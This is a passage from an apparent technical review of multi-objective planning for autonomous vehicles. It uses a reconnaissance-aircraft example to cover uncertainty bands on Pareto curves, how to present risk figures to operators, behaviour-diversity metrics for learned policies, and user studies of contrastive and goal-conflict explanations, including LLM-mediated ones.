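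Another approach is to keep several complete models and treat a plan's result under each as a separate objective. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that a weighted sum with positive weights never selects a plan that another plan beats under every model. A planner that looks only at the worst case can select a plan that ties with another under the worst model but is worse under every other model. The drawback of using weighted sums is that finding the best plan for a given set of weights may not be computationally feasible when the models differ in their transition probabilities.

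### How many flights it takes

The hardest probabilities to estimate are often those of rare losses. Suppose the true loss rate of a standoff pass is 5%, and the operator wants an estimate within two percentage points with 95% confidence. The usual approximation gives

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.02^2} \approx 456$$

flights, of which about 23 would end with the loss of the aircraft. Without any prior idea of the rate, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's) asks for about 4,600.

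Short flight records are much less informative than they look. One loss in 20 flights also gives an estimate of 5%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 25%. A record with no losses helps more, since 42 flights are enough to rule out a loss rate above 7% at the same confidence. But if the true rate is 5%, the chance of 42 flights without a loss is only 12%.

These formulas also assume that every recorded flight faced the same danger as the next one will. Estimates based on flights against other targets, or on flights made before the defences were upgraded, can be wrong by more than their confidence intervals suggest.

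### Drawing a band instead of a line

Suppose a unit has records of 200 standoff passes with 10 losses and 100 close passes with 20 losses. The estimated survival probabilities are still 0.95 and 0.8, but their 95% intervals are 0.910 to 0.976 for a standoff pass and 0.708 to 0.873 for a close pass. The chance that both intervals contain the true probabilities is at least 90%. For simplicity, the example assumes that the chances of getting an image are known.

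The operator can then draw one curve from the estimates, one from the lower ends of the intervals and one from the upper ends. Every plan does at least as well when passes are safer, so the true curve lies between the outer two if both intervals are right. A requirement below the lower curve is then attainable, one above the upper curve is not, and anything in between is undecided. With acquisition of at least 0.9, the best survival is 0.782 on the lower curve, 0.865 on the middle and 0.924 on the upper. Data from three hundred flights and thirty lost aircraft are therefore not enough to tell whether the operator can achieve acquisition of 0.9 with survival of 0.85, or even 0.9.

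Plans on the lower curve have a performance guarantee. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) proves a guarantee of this type for models whose state consists of several variables. If the learned ranges contain the true model with a chosen confidence, the robust policy does at least as well in reality as its computed value, with the same confidence.

Each plan has its own band:

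| Policy | Estimated survival | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standoff twice | 0.926 | 0.869 | 0.964 |
| Standoff then close | 0.855 | 0.777 | 0.914 |
| Close once | 0.8 | 0.708 | 0.873 |
| Close twice | 0.784 | 0.687 | 0.862 |

On the point estimates, "standoff then close" dominates "close once", but their bands overlap and the order can reverse. If survival is 0.910 for a standoff pass and 0.873 for a close pass, the aircraft returns with probability 0.852 under "standoff then close" and 0.873 under "close once". This is not the most likely case, because both estimates would have to be wrong by a wide margin in opposite directions, but it is consistent with the records. An operator who deleted "close once" from the list because of the point estimates would be relying on a difference that the data don't establish.

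One plan can also be better than another for every possible set of probabilities even though their bands overlap. The bands for "standoff twice" and "standoff then close" overlap, but "standoff twice" is always safer. The two plans share their first pass, so an error there affects both. They differ only in the second pass, where the worst standoff figure (0.910) is better than the best close figure (0.873). The reliable test is to compute the difference between two plans for each possible set of probabilities and see whether it ever changes sign.

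### Simulators and learned policies

An operator can simulate thousands of flights, but more runs only narrow the band around the simulator's estimate, which may be wrong. If the simulator uses a survival probability of 0.8 for a close pass, its estimate for "standoff then close" will converge on 0.855, even if the true value is 0.8075. To account for such errors, the operator can repeat the runs with different values for the uncertain inputs and draw the band from all the results.

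Policies found by learning or random search have a further source of error, because the search tends to select policies that were lucky in testing. Suppose twenty policies all have a true survival probability of 0.85, and each gets 200 test flights. The highest-scoring one will show a survival rate of about 0.9 on average. Re-estimating the selected policy's survival probability from new test flights removes this bias.

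*Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)* corrects in advance for the greater chance of error when many policies are tested. The method samples policies at random and represents each as a 32-bit number. A fixed formula combines that number with the current state to choose an action, so the program never has to store the policy or the model's states. It simulates each policy and draws a confidence box around the results, with one interval per goal. To be 95% confident that all the boxes are correct, it divides the permitted 5% error among their intervals. With seven policies and two goals, each of the 14 intervals would need about 99.6% confidence, which takes a little over twice as many simulation runs as 95%.

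Joining the most pessimistic corners of the boxes gives a lower curve that is valid with the stated confidence. No finite number of runs gives a valid upper curve, because the search may have missed a better policy. The guarantee covers only the randomness of the simulation, not errors in the simulator's probabilities.

### Threats that adapt

The 0.8 for a close pass might itself be an average. Suppose the aircraft can fly close by an east or a west route, and the defender has one launcher. The aircraft survives with probability 0.6 on the guarded route and 1 on the other. If the launcher is equally likely to be on either side, the survival probability is 0.8 on both routes, and a planner that treats those odds as fixed may as well always fly east. If the defender notices and moves the launcher east, the survival probability drops to 0.6 for a close pass and 0.76 for "standoff then close".

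A stochastic game can treat the defender as a second player, like the operator in PRISM's surveillance model. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cover turn-based games, in which one player moves at a time, and concurrent games, in which the players choose simultaneously. If the defender can see the route before placing the launcher, the aircraft can guarantee a survival probability of only 0.6. If neither side can see the other's choice before making its own, the aircraft can pick a route by tossing a coin and survive with probability 0.8 wherever the launcher is, which restores the original 0.855 for "standoff then close". An interval from 0.6 to 1 would give the pessimistic answer in both cases, because it applies the worst odds to whichever action the aircraft takes.

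More flight records would not have helped the planner foresee this problem. If earlier crews varied their routes, their records would correctly show a survival rate of 0.8 on each side, but that rate would hold only while crews kept varying their routes.

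## Showing the trade-off to an operator

An operator who sees only the Pareto curve has to pick out the plans on it, judge the slope between them and work out what two separate probabilities mean for one flight. A small table is easier to use. For the reconnaissance mission, the four corner plans have these average results over 1,000 missions:

| Plan | Images | Aircraft lost | Image and aircraft | Image only | Aircraft only | Neither |
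|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Standoff twice | 738 | 74 | 701 | 37 | 226 | 37 |
| Standoff then close | 928 | 145 | 817 | 111 | 38 | 35 |
| Close twice | 972 | 216 | 778 | 194 | 6 | 22 |

Because of rounding, the four endings in the middle two rows add up to 1,001.

Moving from "standoff twice" to "standoff then close" adds the 190 images and 71 aircraft losses calculated earlier, or 2.7 extra images per extra aircraft lost. Broken down by the four endings, about 188 fewer missions bring the aircraft home without an image, 116 more end with both image and aircraft, and 74 more end with an image but no aircraft. The number that end with neither falls slightly, so the extra losses all occur on missions that also produce an image. Moving on to "close twice" adds 45 more images, but it is less attractive than that gain alone would make it, because 39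 fewer missions end with both image and aircraft.

The display also has to show how uncertain these differences are. Based on the 300 recorded passes, and taking the chances of getting an image as known, switching to "standoff then close" gains between 182 and 195 more images but loses between 17 and 131 more aircraft. An operator who saw only the estimate of 71 more aircraft lost would think it was about as precise as the estimate for images. The range should be for the difference between the plans, not for each plan separately, as explained in the previous section.

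A stated chance needs a reference class, the group of events it refers to. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for developers of patient decision aids, criticises statements such as "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%" for leaving this out. "A 14.5% chance of loss" could likewise refer to a pass, a mission or a season. For a unit that expects to fly ten missions, counts per ten may be easier to picture. "Standoff twice" would average 7.4 images and 0.7 lost aircraft, while "standoff then close" would average 9.3 images and 1.5 lost aircraft.

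### Percentages, frequencies and framing

Most evidence on presenting such numbers comes from health research, and none of the studies below tested vehicle operators. Operators may read risk figures more often than the participants did, and they make decisions about a mission rather than about their own health.

Kube, Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, asked 244 volunteers to imagine taking four medicines and estimate their own risk of a side effect. Each volunteer saw the risks either as percentages or as frequencies such as "1 in 10", and either as the chance of having the side effect or as the chance of avoiding it. Volunteers expected more side effects when they saw the chance of having them, and also when they saw frequencies.

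| Stated risk | Effect of framing | Effect of frequency or percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.097 | 0.083 |
| 1% | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 0.1% | 0.036 | 0.032 |
| 0.01% | 0.008 (not significant) | 0.001 (not significant) |

These effect sizes are partial eta squared, the share of the variation in the volunteers' answers that one factor explains after allowing for the other. The effects shrink as the risk falls, but the volunteers could answer only in whole percentages, which may have hidden differences at the two lowest risk levels. The reconnaissance aircraft's loss rates of 7% to 22% are closest to the top row, where wording mattered most.

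Changing what people expect does not necessarily change what they experience or do. In two laboratory experiments with 179 and 110 people, Kube and colleagues gave participants an inactive cream and described itching as a possible side effect. The wording made no significant difference to how many people reported itching, though so few did (11% and 17%) that an effect would have been hard to detect. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), a review of studies on health risks, found far stronger evidence that presentation affects perceptions than that it affects behaviour. An operator may therefore feel differently about a plan after reading "145 lost" instead of "855 returned", but this evidence does not show that they would choose a different plan.

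Changing from percentages to counts also affects how large a risk seems. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021), percentages gave the most consistent impression of risk but made it seem lowest. The same risk seemed higher as "x out of 100", higher still as "x out of 1000" and highest as "1 in x". The study suggests showing both a percentage and a frequency with a large denominator. It also recommends giving the number of people who die and translating it once into the number who survive. For the aircraft, the equivalent is "145 lost in 1,000 missions, so 855 return". Participants preferred to see only the number of survivors, but may have understood those figures less well.

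The "1 in x" format is a poor choice for comparing plans. Pighin (2023) cites evidence that people find it hard to calculate with and that it distorts their sense of how likely an event is. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies in which people compared two probabilities. Most of the evidence was weak because few studies were comparable, but strong evidence showed that differences are easier to calculate from rates per 100 or 1,000 than from "1 in x". The loss rates of "standoff twice" and "standoff then close" are roughly 1 in 14 and 1 in 7. The operator has to remember that the smaller number means the greater danger, and can't simply subtract one from the other. If the rates are shown as 74 and 145 per 1,000, the operator can subtract them directly.

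Words such as "unlikely" are even more open to interpretation. *Words and numbers* (2024) describes a test in which medical and journalism students placed such words on a scale from 0 (definitely will not happen) to 10 (definitely will). A unit could give its own staff the same test before using such words on a display. If one person puts "unlikely" at 1 and another at 4, the word needs a number beside it.

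### Reading several outcomes together

An operator may want to know how often a lost aircraft had sent its image before it was lost. In the table, 111 of the 145 aircraft lost under "standoff then close" had done so, or about 77%. Someone given only the conditional percentages for each pass would need Bayes' rule to get the same answer. Counts like those in the table, which divide one imagined group into subgroups, are called natural frequencies.

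Two experiments suggest that natural frequencies help with this kind of question. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students made 7% of inferences correctly with probabilities and 45% with natural frequencies. The corresponding figures in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* were 19.7% and 38.8%. Even with natural frequencies, more than half of the answers were wrong, so when designers know which conditional probability an operator will need, the display should state it directly.

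Natural frequencies do not help with every question. *How general is the natural frequency effect* (2024) tested joint probabilities, such as the chance that the aircraft obtains an image *and* returns. It compared probabilities with natural frequencies in plain text and in four kinds of diagram or table. Participants did better with probabilities in text, in a two-by-two table and in one kind of diagram, but not in tree diagrams. The four endings of the reconnaissance mission form a two-by-two table, so percentages may work better for them. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (2025) found that odds were clearer than natural frequencies when people had to combine the results of several tests. A display might therefore use percentages for the endings and counts for the differences between plans, but this combination would need testing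 on operators.

Pictures can help too. Benda and colleagues found that adding graphics makes differences between probabilities easier to calculate. In *Too Worried to Judge*, participants rated information as less difficult when they saw icons instead of written frequencies. The average difficulty ratings were 3.04 for icons and 4.07 for written frequencies in a breast cancer scenario, and 2.89 and 3.65 in a hypertension scenario (partial eta squared 0.084 overall). *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women* (2025) found that people preferred a grid of 100 human figures to other graphics and most often read it correctly, although an earlier study it cites found a preference for pie charts.

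A grid of 100 aircraft icons would show 7 losses under "standoff twice" and 14 or 15 under "standoff then close". The grid has to include the aircraft that return, because Ancker and colleagues list pictures that show only the affected cases among the formats that change how people perceive a risk.

### Shortening a long list

Four plans fit on a screen, but the curves for the team-formation models described earlier had up to 61 points, and learned sets can contain over a hundred policies. One way to shorten the list is to look for bend points, also called knees, where the exchange rate worsens sharply.

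Different definitions of a bend point can select different plans. A common definition selects the corner farthest above the straight line joining the ends of the curve. This is "standoff twice", whose survival probability is 0.090 above the line, compared with 0.061 for "standoff then close". Another definition selects the corner where the exchange rate grows by the largest factor. This is "standoff then close", where the rate grows by a factor of about 4.25, compared with 3.75 at "standoff twice".

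Judging the bend by eye is no more reliable, because which bend looks sharpest depends on how the axes are scaled. If both axes use the same scale, the curve turns by about 15 degrees at "standoff twice" and 37 at "standoff then close". Stretching each axis to fill the same length changes the turns to about 35 and 23 degrees, which moves the sharper bend to "standoff twice". The shape of the curve also doesn't show what an image is worth. An operator who values an image at two aircraft should choose "close twice", which is not a bend point on any of these measures.

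Clustering groups similar plans so that the operator can start with one group or with one example from each. Grouping the reconnaissance plans by their first pass separates the three that begin with a standoff pass from the three that begin with a close pass. If the display used "standoff twice" to represent its group, the operator might never learn that the group also contains a plan with 190 more images per 1,000 missions. Showing each group's range of results reduces this risk.

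Mone and colleagues describe an earlier method by Osika and others (2024) that groups learned policies by behaviour and results, and produces video highlights of important moments. It needs the policy's estimates of how good each action is, which are not always available, and Mone and colleagues consider it highly sensitive to design choices.

The operator can also narrow the list step by step. A limit of 150 lost aircraft per 1,000 missions removes "close twice" from the four corner plans, and a minimum of 700 images removes "stay home". One question about the exchange rate then decides between the remaining two. On a longer list, seven answers that each halve the number of remaining plans reduce 100 plans to one. However, a limit can remove a good plan that only just misses it. A limit of 140 instead of 150 would have removed "standoff then close" for losing five aircraft too many, so the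 display should keep near misses visible.

*Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* (2024) found little evidence that interaction itself improves understanding. It reviewed studies of adults with no medical training and included only those that compared formats and measured the results quantitatively, which excluded many high-quality studies of how people use displays. The review therefore leaves open whether interactive tools would help trained operators narrow down a set of plans.

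### Success at different stages of a mission

Each point on the Pareto curve gives a plan's chances at the start of the mission. An operator may also want to know how those chances depend on the time or energy left. Storm's algorithm for several budgets, described earlier, already computes this, so its developers proposed plotting it.

They demonstrated the plots on a model of a Mars rover that carries out experiments with uncertain duration, energy use and scientific value. The curve showed the trade-off between returning to base with a scientific value of at least 100 and returning with at least 140, given 175 units of time and 100 of energy. Further plots each used colour to show one plan's chance of success for every combination of remaining time and energy. For one plan, extra time helped little when energy was low but significantly when there was enough energy. An operator could use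 such plots to see whether a shortage of time or energy threatens the mission, and to compare how well two plans would cope with it.

A flat coloured plot can show only three of the rover example's five quantities (two success probabilities, time, energy and scientific value). For the hidden quantities, the program uses either the best or the worst case. The same remaining time and energy can look promising on one plot and hopeless on another, so the label must make clear which case applies. The developers' experiments measured the algorithm's speed but not how well people understood the plots.

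### Similar scores, different behaviour

Two plans can have the same probabilities of acquisition and survival and still behave differently. "Standoff once" has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.95. The operator can get the same numbers by choosing at random between "standoff twice", with probability 0.68, and "stay home". The aircraft makes one pass on every mission under "standoff once", but under the random choice it stays at base on almost a third of missions and may make two passes on the others. A commander who has promised other units that an aircraft will be overhead would care about this difference, but neither objective measures it.

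In a small model, the display can describe each plan in words or list its average number of passes. A learned policy may have no simple description. Mone and colleagues therefore developed a way to find pairs of policies with similar scores but different behaviour. They record 50 runs of each policy, and a neural network called an encoder converts each run into a point with three coordinates. To train the encoder, they pass each run through it twice, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time. The encoder learns to place the two resulting points close together and points from other runs farther away. The average of a policy's points represents its behaviour.

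The method then checks whether each policy has the same neighbours by score as by behaviour. For each policy $i$, let $B_i$ be the set of policies that are among its $k$ nearest by score but not among its $k$ nearest by behaviour. Let $\rho_i(j)$ be the position of policy $j$ when the others are ranked by how far their behaviour is from that of $i$. With $N$ policies, the measure called continuity is

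$$C=1-\frac{D}{D_{\max}},\qquad D=\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in B_i}\big(\rho_i(j)-k\big),\qquad D_{\max}=\tfrac12\,Nk\,(2N-3k-1).$$

$D$ is a total penalty, which is larger when a neighbour by score is far away in behaviour. $D_{\max}$ is the largest value the penalty can take when $k$ is small compared with $N$. Continuity therefore falls from 1 towards 0 when policies with similar scores behave differently, which is the case that could mislead an operator. Trustworthiness is the same measure with scores and behaviour exchanged, and it falls when policies that behave alike have different scores. Mone and colleagues used $k=2$ and obtained these averages:

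| Simulated task | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine, treasures on both sides | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Submarine, treasures along one smooth path | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot (80 policies) | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot (160 policies) | 0.945 | 0.951 |

The first row is the earlier example, in which neighbouring policies on the curve send the submarine left or right. A simple hand-made description that counted moves left, right and down gave similar values, 0.57 and 0.50. The encoder therefore distinguished left from right without anyone defining the difference.

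High averages can still hide important differences between individual policies, so Mone and colleagues also plot each pair of neighbouring policies separately. The horizontal axis shows how far apart their scores are, and the vertical axis shows how far apart their behaviour is. The researchers watched videos of some pairs in the upper left, which have similar scores but different behaviour.

On Hopper, one flagged policy made aggressive jumps and often lost its balance, while its neighbour made small, careful movements. None of the three objectives (forward progress, jump height and low effort) directly measures balance. On HalfCheetah, the researchers could see no obvious difference between the two policies they selected. The encoder also produced differences of varying size on the smooth submarine task, where every step between neighbours should have been equal. A flag is therefore only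 a reason to look at two policies more closely. Mone and colleagues describe in detail only pairs that stood out in the plots, so their study does not show how often unflagged pairs differ just as much.

A difference found this way may reveal that an objective is missing from the model, such as keeping the submarine out of another country's waters. After seeing both routes, the operator can ask to add this as an objective or constraint, and the planner can compute a new curve. The method cannot tell whether a difference points to a missing objective, because it has no information about which differences matter to the people involved.

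### Which behaviour produces the trade-off

*TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) tries to identify which parts of a learned policy's behaviour are responsible for its balance between objectives. For a given set of weights, the method records 25 runs of the policy, cuts them into overlapping segments of 20 steps and groups similar segments. It then trains one imitation policy on all the segments and others on all but one group. If leaving out a group improves one objective and worsens the other, the behaviour in that group probably affects the trade-off.

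The clearest changes were on HalfCheetah, with equal weights on speed and energy saving. Higher numbers are better for both objectives:

| Training data | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without group 0 (short, slow hops) | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without group 1 (long, fast strides) | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without group 2 (long, fast strides) | 1,273 | 2,360 |

Two of the groups have the expected effect. When the training data leaves out the slow hops, the robot becomes 34% faster and saves less energy. When it leaves out the fast strides of group 2, the robot becomes 29% slower and saves more energy. Group 1 does not fit this explanation, because leaving out its fast strides also makes the robot faster.

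Some of the changes may come from the training process. The tables give one result per policy, with no measure of how much results vary when training is repeated. The imitation policy can also differ considerably from the original. On a simulated swimming robot, with the objectives weighted equally, the original scored 130 for speed and the imitation 100. On HalfCheetah, with three-quarters of the weight given to speed, leaving out any one group changed each objective by less than 5%.

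Rajapakse and colleagues also combine the two changes into a single score, using a formula with the user's preferences as weights. The published HalfCheetah scores appear to omit these weights, so they cannot be compared with most of the scores for the other robots.

Neither this study nor the one by Mone and colleagues tested its method on users. In both, the researchers themselves looked at the robots' behaviour. It is therefore unknown whether operators who saw the flagged pairs or the groups of segments would choose more suitable policies or predict a vehicle's behaviour more accurately.

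In the reconnaissance mission, the planner can calculate the exact effect of a behaviour. If the aircraft goes home instead of making the close second pass in "standoff then close", 1,000 missions produce 428 fewer images and lose 95 fewer aircraft. If it makes another standoff pass instead, they produce 190 fewer images and lose 71 fewer aircraft. The effect of the close pass therefore depends on what replaces it. An operator can specify the replacement in this small model, but in TREX the replacement is whatever the retrained policy learns to do.

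## Explaining a plan by the alternatives it gave up

An operator who receives a single recommended plan may want to know why the planner did not choose a safer one. A contrastive explanation compares the plan with an alternative the planner rejected. In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) developed a way to generate such explanations from an MDP with several objectives. They also tested whether the explanations help people notice when a robot's plan does not fit their priorities.

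### One alternative for each objective

The method starts with a plan that is best for some fixed set of weights. For each objective in turn, it looks for another undominated plan that does better on that objective, so that the user can see what the improvement would cost elsewhere. Let $\sigma^*$ be the recommended plan, $J_i(\sigma)$ the expected cost of plan $\sigma$ on objective $i$, and $k_j$ the planner's weights. The alternative for objective $i$ is the solution of

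$$\min_{\sigma\ \text{deterministic}}\;\; \sum_{j\neq i} k_j\,J_j(\sigma) \;+\; k_i'\,J_i(\sigma) \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad J_i(\sigma)\;\leq\; J_i(\sigma^*)-\delta_i .$$

The program finds a plan that improves the chosen objective $i$ by at least $\delta_i$ while worsening the others as little as possible. The weight $k_i'$ is small, so improvement beyond $\delta_i$ has little influence on which plan is chosen. The search uses mixed-integer linear programming and covers only deterministic plans, which are easier to describe than randomized ones.

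If no plan improves an objective, the explanation states that its value is already the best possible. Otherwise, a fixed template gives the gain, the loss and the judgement that the gain is not worth the loss. In one of Sukkerd and colleagues' examples, a robot rejects a route that is five minutes shorter because the expected number of collisions would be 0.4 higher. Some objectives have no natural unit. A total "intrusiveness" score would mean nothing to most people, so the explanation gives the number of places at each level instead, for example five where the robot is not intrusive and two where it is somewhat intrusive.

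Suppose the planner for the reconnaissance mission values an image and an aircraft equally and recommends "standoff then close". It then has two alternatives to explain:

> A second standoff pass instead of a close one would save 71 aircraft per 1,000 missions but produce 190 fewer images. The planner rejected this plan because saving those aircraft is not worth losing that many images. Close passes on both attempts would produce 45 more images per 1,000 missions but lose 71 more aircraft. The planner rejected this plan too, because the extra images do not justify the losses.

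The last sentence of each explanation only restates the weights that someone gave the planner, so an operator with different priorities should disagree with it. The explanations would be more useful if they also gave the switching point, where an alternative becomes better than the chosen plan. The first alternative is better if an image is worth less than 0.375 aircraft, and the second is better if an image is worth more than about 1.6. The operator can then check the planner's weights against their own priorities.

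### The size of the improvement matters

The minimum improvement $\delta_i$ can determine whether the operator accepts the right plan. "Standoff then close" misses the image with probability 0.0725. If $\delta$ is 0.02, the alternative must miss it with probability at most 0.0525, and only "close twice" qualifies. If $\delta$ is 0.01, "close then standoff" also qualifies, and the program selects it because it loses fewer aircraft than "close twice".

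The operator would then see a much worse trade-off, with 59 more aircraft lost for only 12 or 13 more images. Someone who values an image at two aircraft would rightly reject that and might approve "standoff then close". But "close twice" suits this operator better, since 45 images would be worth about 89 aircraft and only 71 would be lost. The operator could therefore approve the wrong plan even though every figure in the explanation was correct.

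Sukkerd and colleagues discuss the related problem of choosing $\delta$. A very small $\delta$ can produce alternatives too similar to the recommended plan to show the trade-off, while a large one may require an improvement that no plan achieves. With $\delta$ at 0.05, for example, the reconnaissance planner would find no alternative with a better chance of an image, although one exists. They therefore suggest a soft constraint, which permits a smaller improvement but penalizes the shortfall. The penalty also needs tuning, and they leave the choice of its form and of $\delta$ to later work.

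With two objectives, a designer can check whether an operator would prefer another plan by comparing a corner plan with its neighbouring corners on the Pareto curve. The exchange rate between the objectives only worsens along the curve, so if neither neighbour suits the operator better, no other plan does, provided that a weighted sum describes the operator's priorities. This does not work with three objectives, because a corner can have many neighbours and the method shows at most three alternatives, which may not include the plan the operator would prefer.

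### Could people tell whether a plan suited them?

Sukkerd and colleagues tested the explanations on a simulated delivery robot that crosses a building and whose planner tries to keep travel time, collisions and intrusiveness low. They recruited 106 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded seven who gave invalid answers to check questions. Of the remaining 99 people, 50 received explanations and 49 did not.

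Each participant received a cost profile that set a price for each objective, such as one dollar per second of travel. For each of three proposed routes, they then said whether it was the best available under their profile and how confident they were, giving 297 answers in total. The route was the best one for that profile in half of the scenarios, while in the other half the planner had used different, randomly chosen priorities. Both groups saw the route on a map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. The explanation group also saw between one and three alternatives, with the gains and losses of each.

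The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times higher with explanations (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so this does not mean that participants were right 3.8 times as often, although the paper's discussion puts it that way. The fitted model has a baseline of 0.75 on the log-odds scale, adds 1.34 for explanations and subtracts 1.01 when the priorities differ. For a typical participant and question, these coefficients give:

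| Robot's priorities | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the participant's | 68% | 89% |
| Different from the participant's | 44% | 75% |

The second row matters more for safety. Without explanations, people shown a route planned for different priorities approved it more than half the time. Explanations raised the rate of correct answers by about 31 percentage points, but a quarter of answers were still wrong. If the model's other estimates are held fixed, the confidence interval for the odds corresponds to 61% to 85% correct answers in this case.

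Participants did not seem to notice that they were doing worse. On a scale from 0 to 4, average confidence without explanations was 2.83 when the priorities matched and 2.82 when they differed, and the data are consistent with a drop of at most about 0.2. Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 (interval 0.09 to 0.74), which is reasonable given the better answers. But the increase was about the same in both rows of the table, even though people with explanations were still less accurate when the priorities differed. An operator's confidence is therefore a poor sign that the planner has the right weights.

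The experiment does not show which part of the explanation helped. The comparison group had no figures for any alternative and had to guess from the map whether a better route existed. The explanation group could use a calculator to check whether each alternative was cheaper. A plain table of the same alternatives, without the template sentences, might have worked as well.

There are also reasons to expect smaller gains in an operations room. The participants were experienced online workers who had passed a qualification test on applying a cost profile. They were given priorities in dollars and worked without time pressure. An operator may have no exact price for an aircraft and may have to decide in a minute while doing something else. An operator who knows the mission might also spot a bad plan without help more often than someone looking at an unfamiliar floor plan.

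### Explaining single decisions

Sukkerd and colleagues compare whole plans, whereas *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020) compares actions at a single point on a route. The method explains only critical states, where the best and worst available actions differ in expected result by more than a chosen threshold. At one square of the paper's example map, moving east leaves the robot an expected 5.7 squares from its destination and moving south leaves it 9.7, so the explanation is that moving east leads to the shortest route. An explanation can also mention flexibility, measured by the number of important decisions still to come.

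If an image and an aircraft count equally, both decisions in the reconnaissance mission are critical. At base, the best action scores 1.7825 and the worst, staying at base, scores 1. But the two kinds of first pass differ by less than 0.03, so an operator choosing between them could think the choice matters far more than it does. To be useful, the explanation has to compare the best action with the one the operator has in mind.

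One hundred Mechanical Turk workers rated seven types of explanation on three maps. They said they understood an action better when the explanation gave a reason for it, and the reason based on results also raised their trust. Explanations of only the critical states were quicker to read than a list of every move, but they lowered both understanding and trust. Chen and colleagues suggest that people trusted the full list more because it seemed to contain more information, even though the extra moves didn't affect the route. The explanation that combined all the features saved time but didn't bring the expected gain in understanding.

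These ratings measure how well people felt they understood, not what they could work out. Saving time may still be worth some loss of understanding when a decision is urgent, but the experiment used small maps and participants had no decision to make.

### Goals that cannot all be met

Another kind of contrastive explanation explains why a plan does not meet a particular goal. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, built a tool that answers by naming the goals the user would have to give up to meet it. The tool uses deterministic planning, in which every plan either meets a goal or doesn't. Their example has two trucks with three units of fuel each and a list of wishes about deliveries and roads. If the user asks why the red truck uses a certain road, the tool answers that avoiding that road would make it impossible to deliver two of the packages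 with the same truck.

These answers come from minimal conflicts, which are sets of goals that no single plan can meet, though dropping any one goal makes the rest of the set achievable. A minimal correction is a smallest set of goals whose removal makes all the remaining goals achievable. Each correction must include at least one goal from every conflict.

The same idea works for bounds on probabilities, since a conjunctive query can test any set of them. The three requirements from the earlier example (acquisition of at least 0.9, survival of at least 0.85 and at most one expected pass) form a minimal conflict, meaning that no plan meets all three but dropping any one resolves the conflict. An operator who asks why "standoff then close" averages more than one pass would learn that no plan averaging one pass or fewer can meet both probability bounds. However, this answer only treats requirements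 as kept or dropped, and doesn't give the size of the conflict, which a numerical query would.

The first test of the tool, with six planning researchers, was too small to support many firm conclusions. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues then ran a much larger test with online workers, reported in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (2022). In each of three planning tasks, 50 people could ask about conflicts and 50 could not. Each goal was worth points, and participants had up to 30 minutes to find an attainable set of goals with the highest total. They earned a bonus for better results.

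| Task | Goals | Minimal conflicts | Effect of explanations on points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a family's afternoon | 13 | 25 | Significantly better throughout |
| Delivering packages with limited fuel | 15 | 37 | Significantly better from 15 minutes onwards |
| Collecting data with a Mars rover | 14 | 102 | No significant difference |

The average was higher with explanations in all three tasks. The rover task, which is the closest to an autonomous mission, had the weakest result. People who had used the tool before gained more from explanations on that task, but the difference was still not significant. Participants rated the explanations at about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness in every task, so their ratings did not match the measured benefit.

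The comparison may slightly favour the explanations. Eifler and colleagues removed people who had access to explanations but never asked a question, and they did not apply an equivalent filter for lack of effort to the other group. Many participants also took part in more than one task, so the three results are not fully independent. As in the robot study, the priorities were assigned. An earlier version of the study, *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, notes that NASA employees would have been ideal for the rover task but could not take part for administrative reasons.

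When the researchers asked people who had not been given explanations what they would have liked to know, 16% of answers concerned conflicts between goals. Another 14% concerned the planning model, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect. A list of conflicts does not answer questions about the model. If the real trucks can exchange packages and the model does not allow it, some of the reported conflicts do not exist.

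### Language models as go-betweens

A list of conflicts soon becomes too long to read, and people do not phrase questions the way a planner needs them. *Conversational Goal-Conflict Explanations in Planning via Multi-Agent LLMs* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2025) proposes using large language models as translators between the user and the planner. One model turns the user's question into a formal query, the planning software computes the conflicts and corrections, and another model puts the result into ordinary language. The user can then ask follow-up questions or request a summary.

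Fouilhé and colleagues justify this division of work by saying that language models are unreliable at complex planning. That reason may not last. Their later work cites a 2025 paper titled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. A better reason to keep the division is that the planning software establishes each conflict by an exhaustive method. If a language model guessed the conflicts, the operator would have no grounds for relying on them, even if they were correct.

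In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) compared the chat system with a menu of fixed questions and template answers. They used a harder version of the family task, with 19 goals, 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. The 131 participants had 15 minutes and could score at most 27 points.

| Measure | Chat (66 people) | Templates (65 people) |
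|---|---|---|
| Average points | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached the maximum | 10 | 9 |
| Average number of questions asked | 11.4 | 22.8 |

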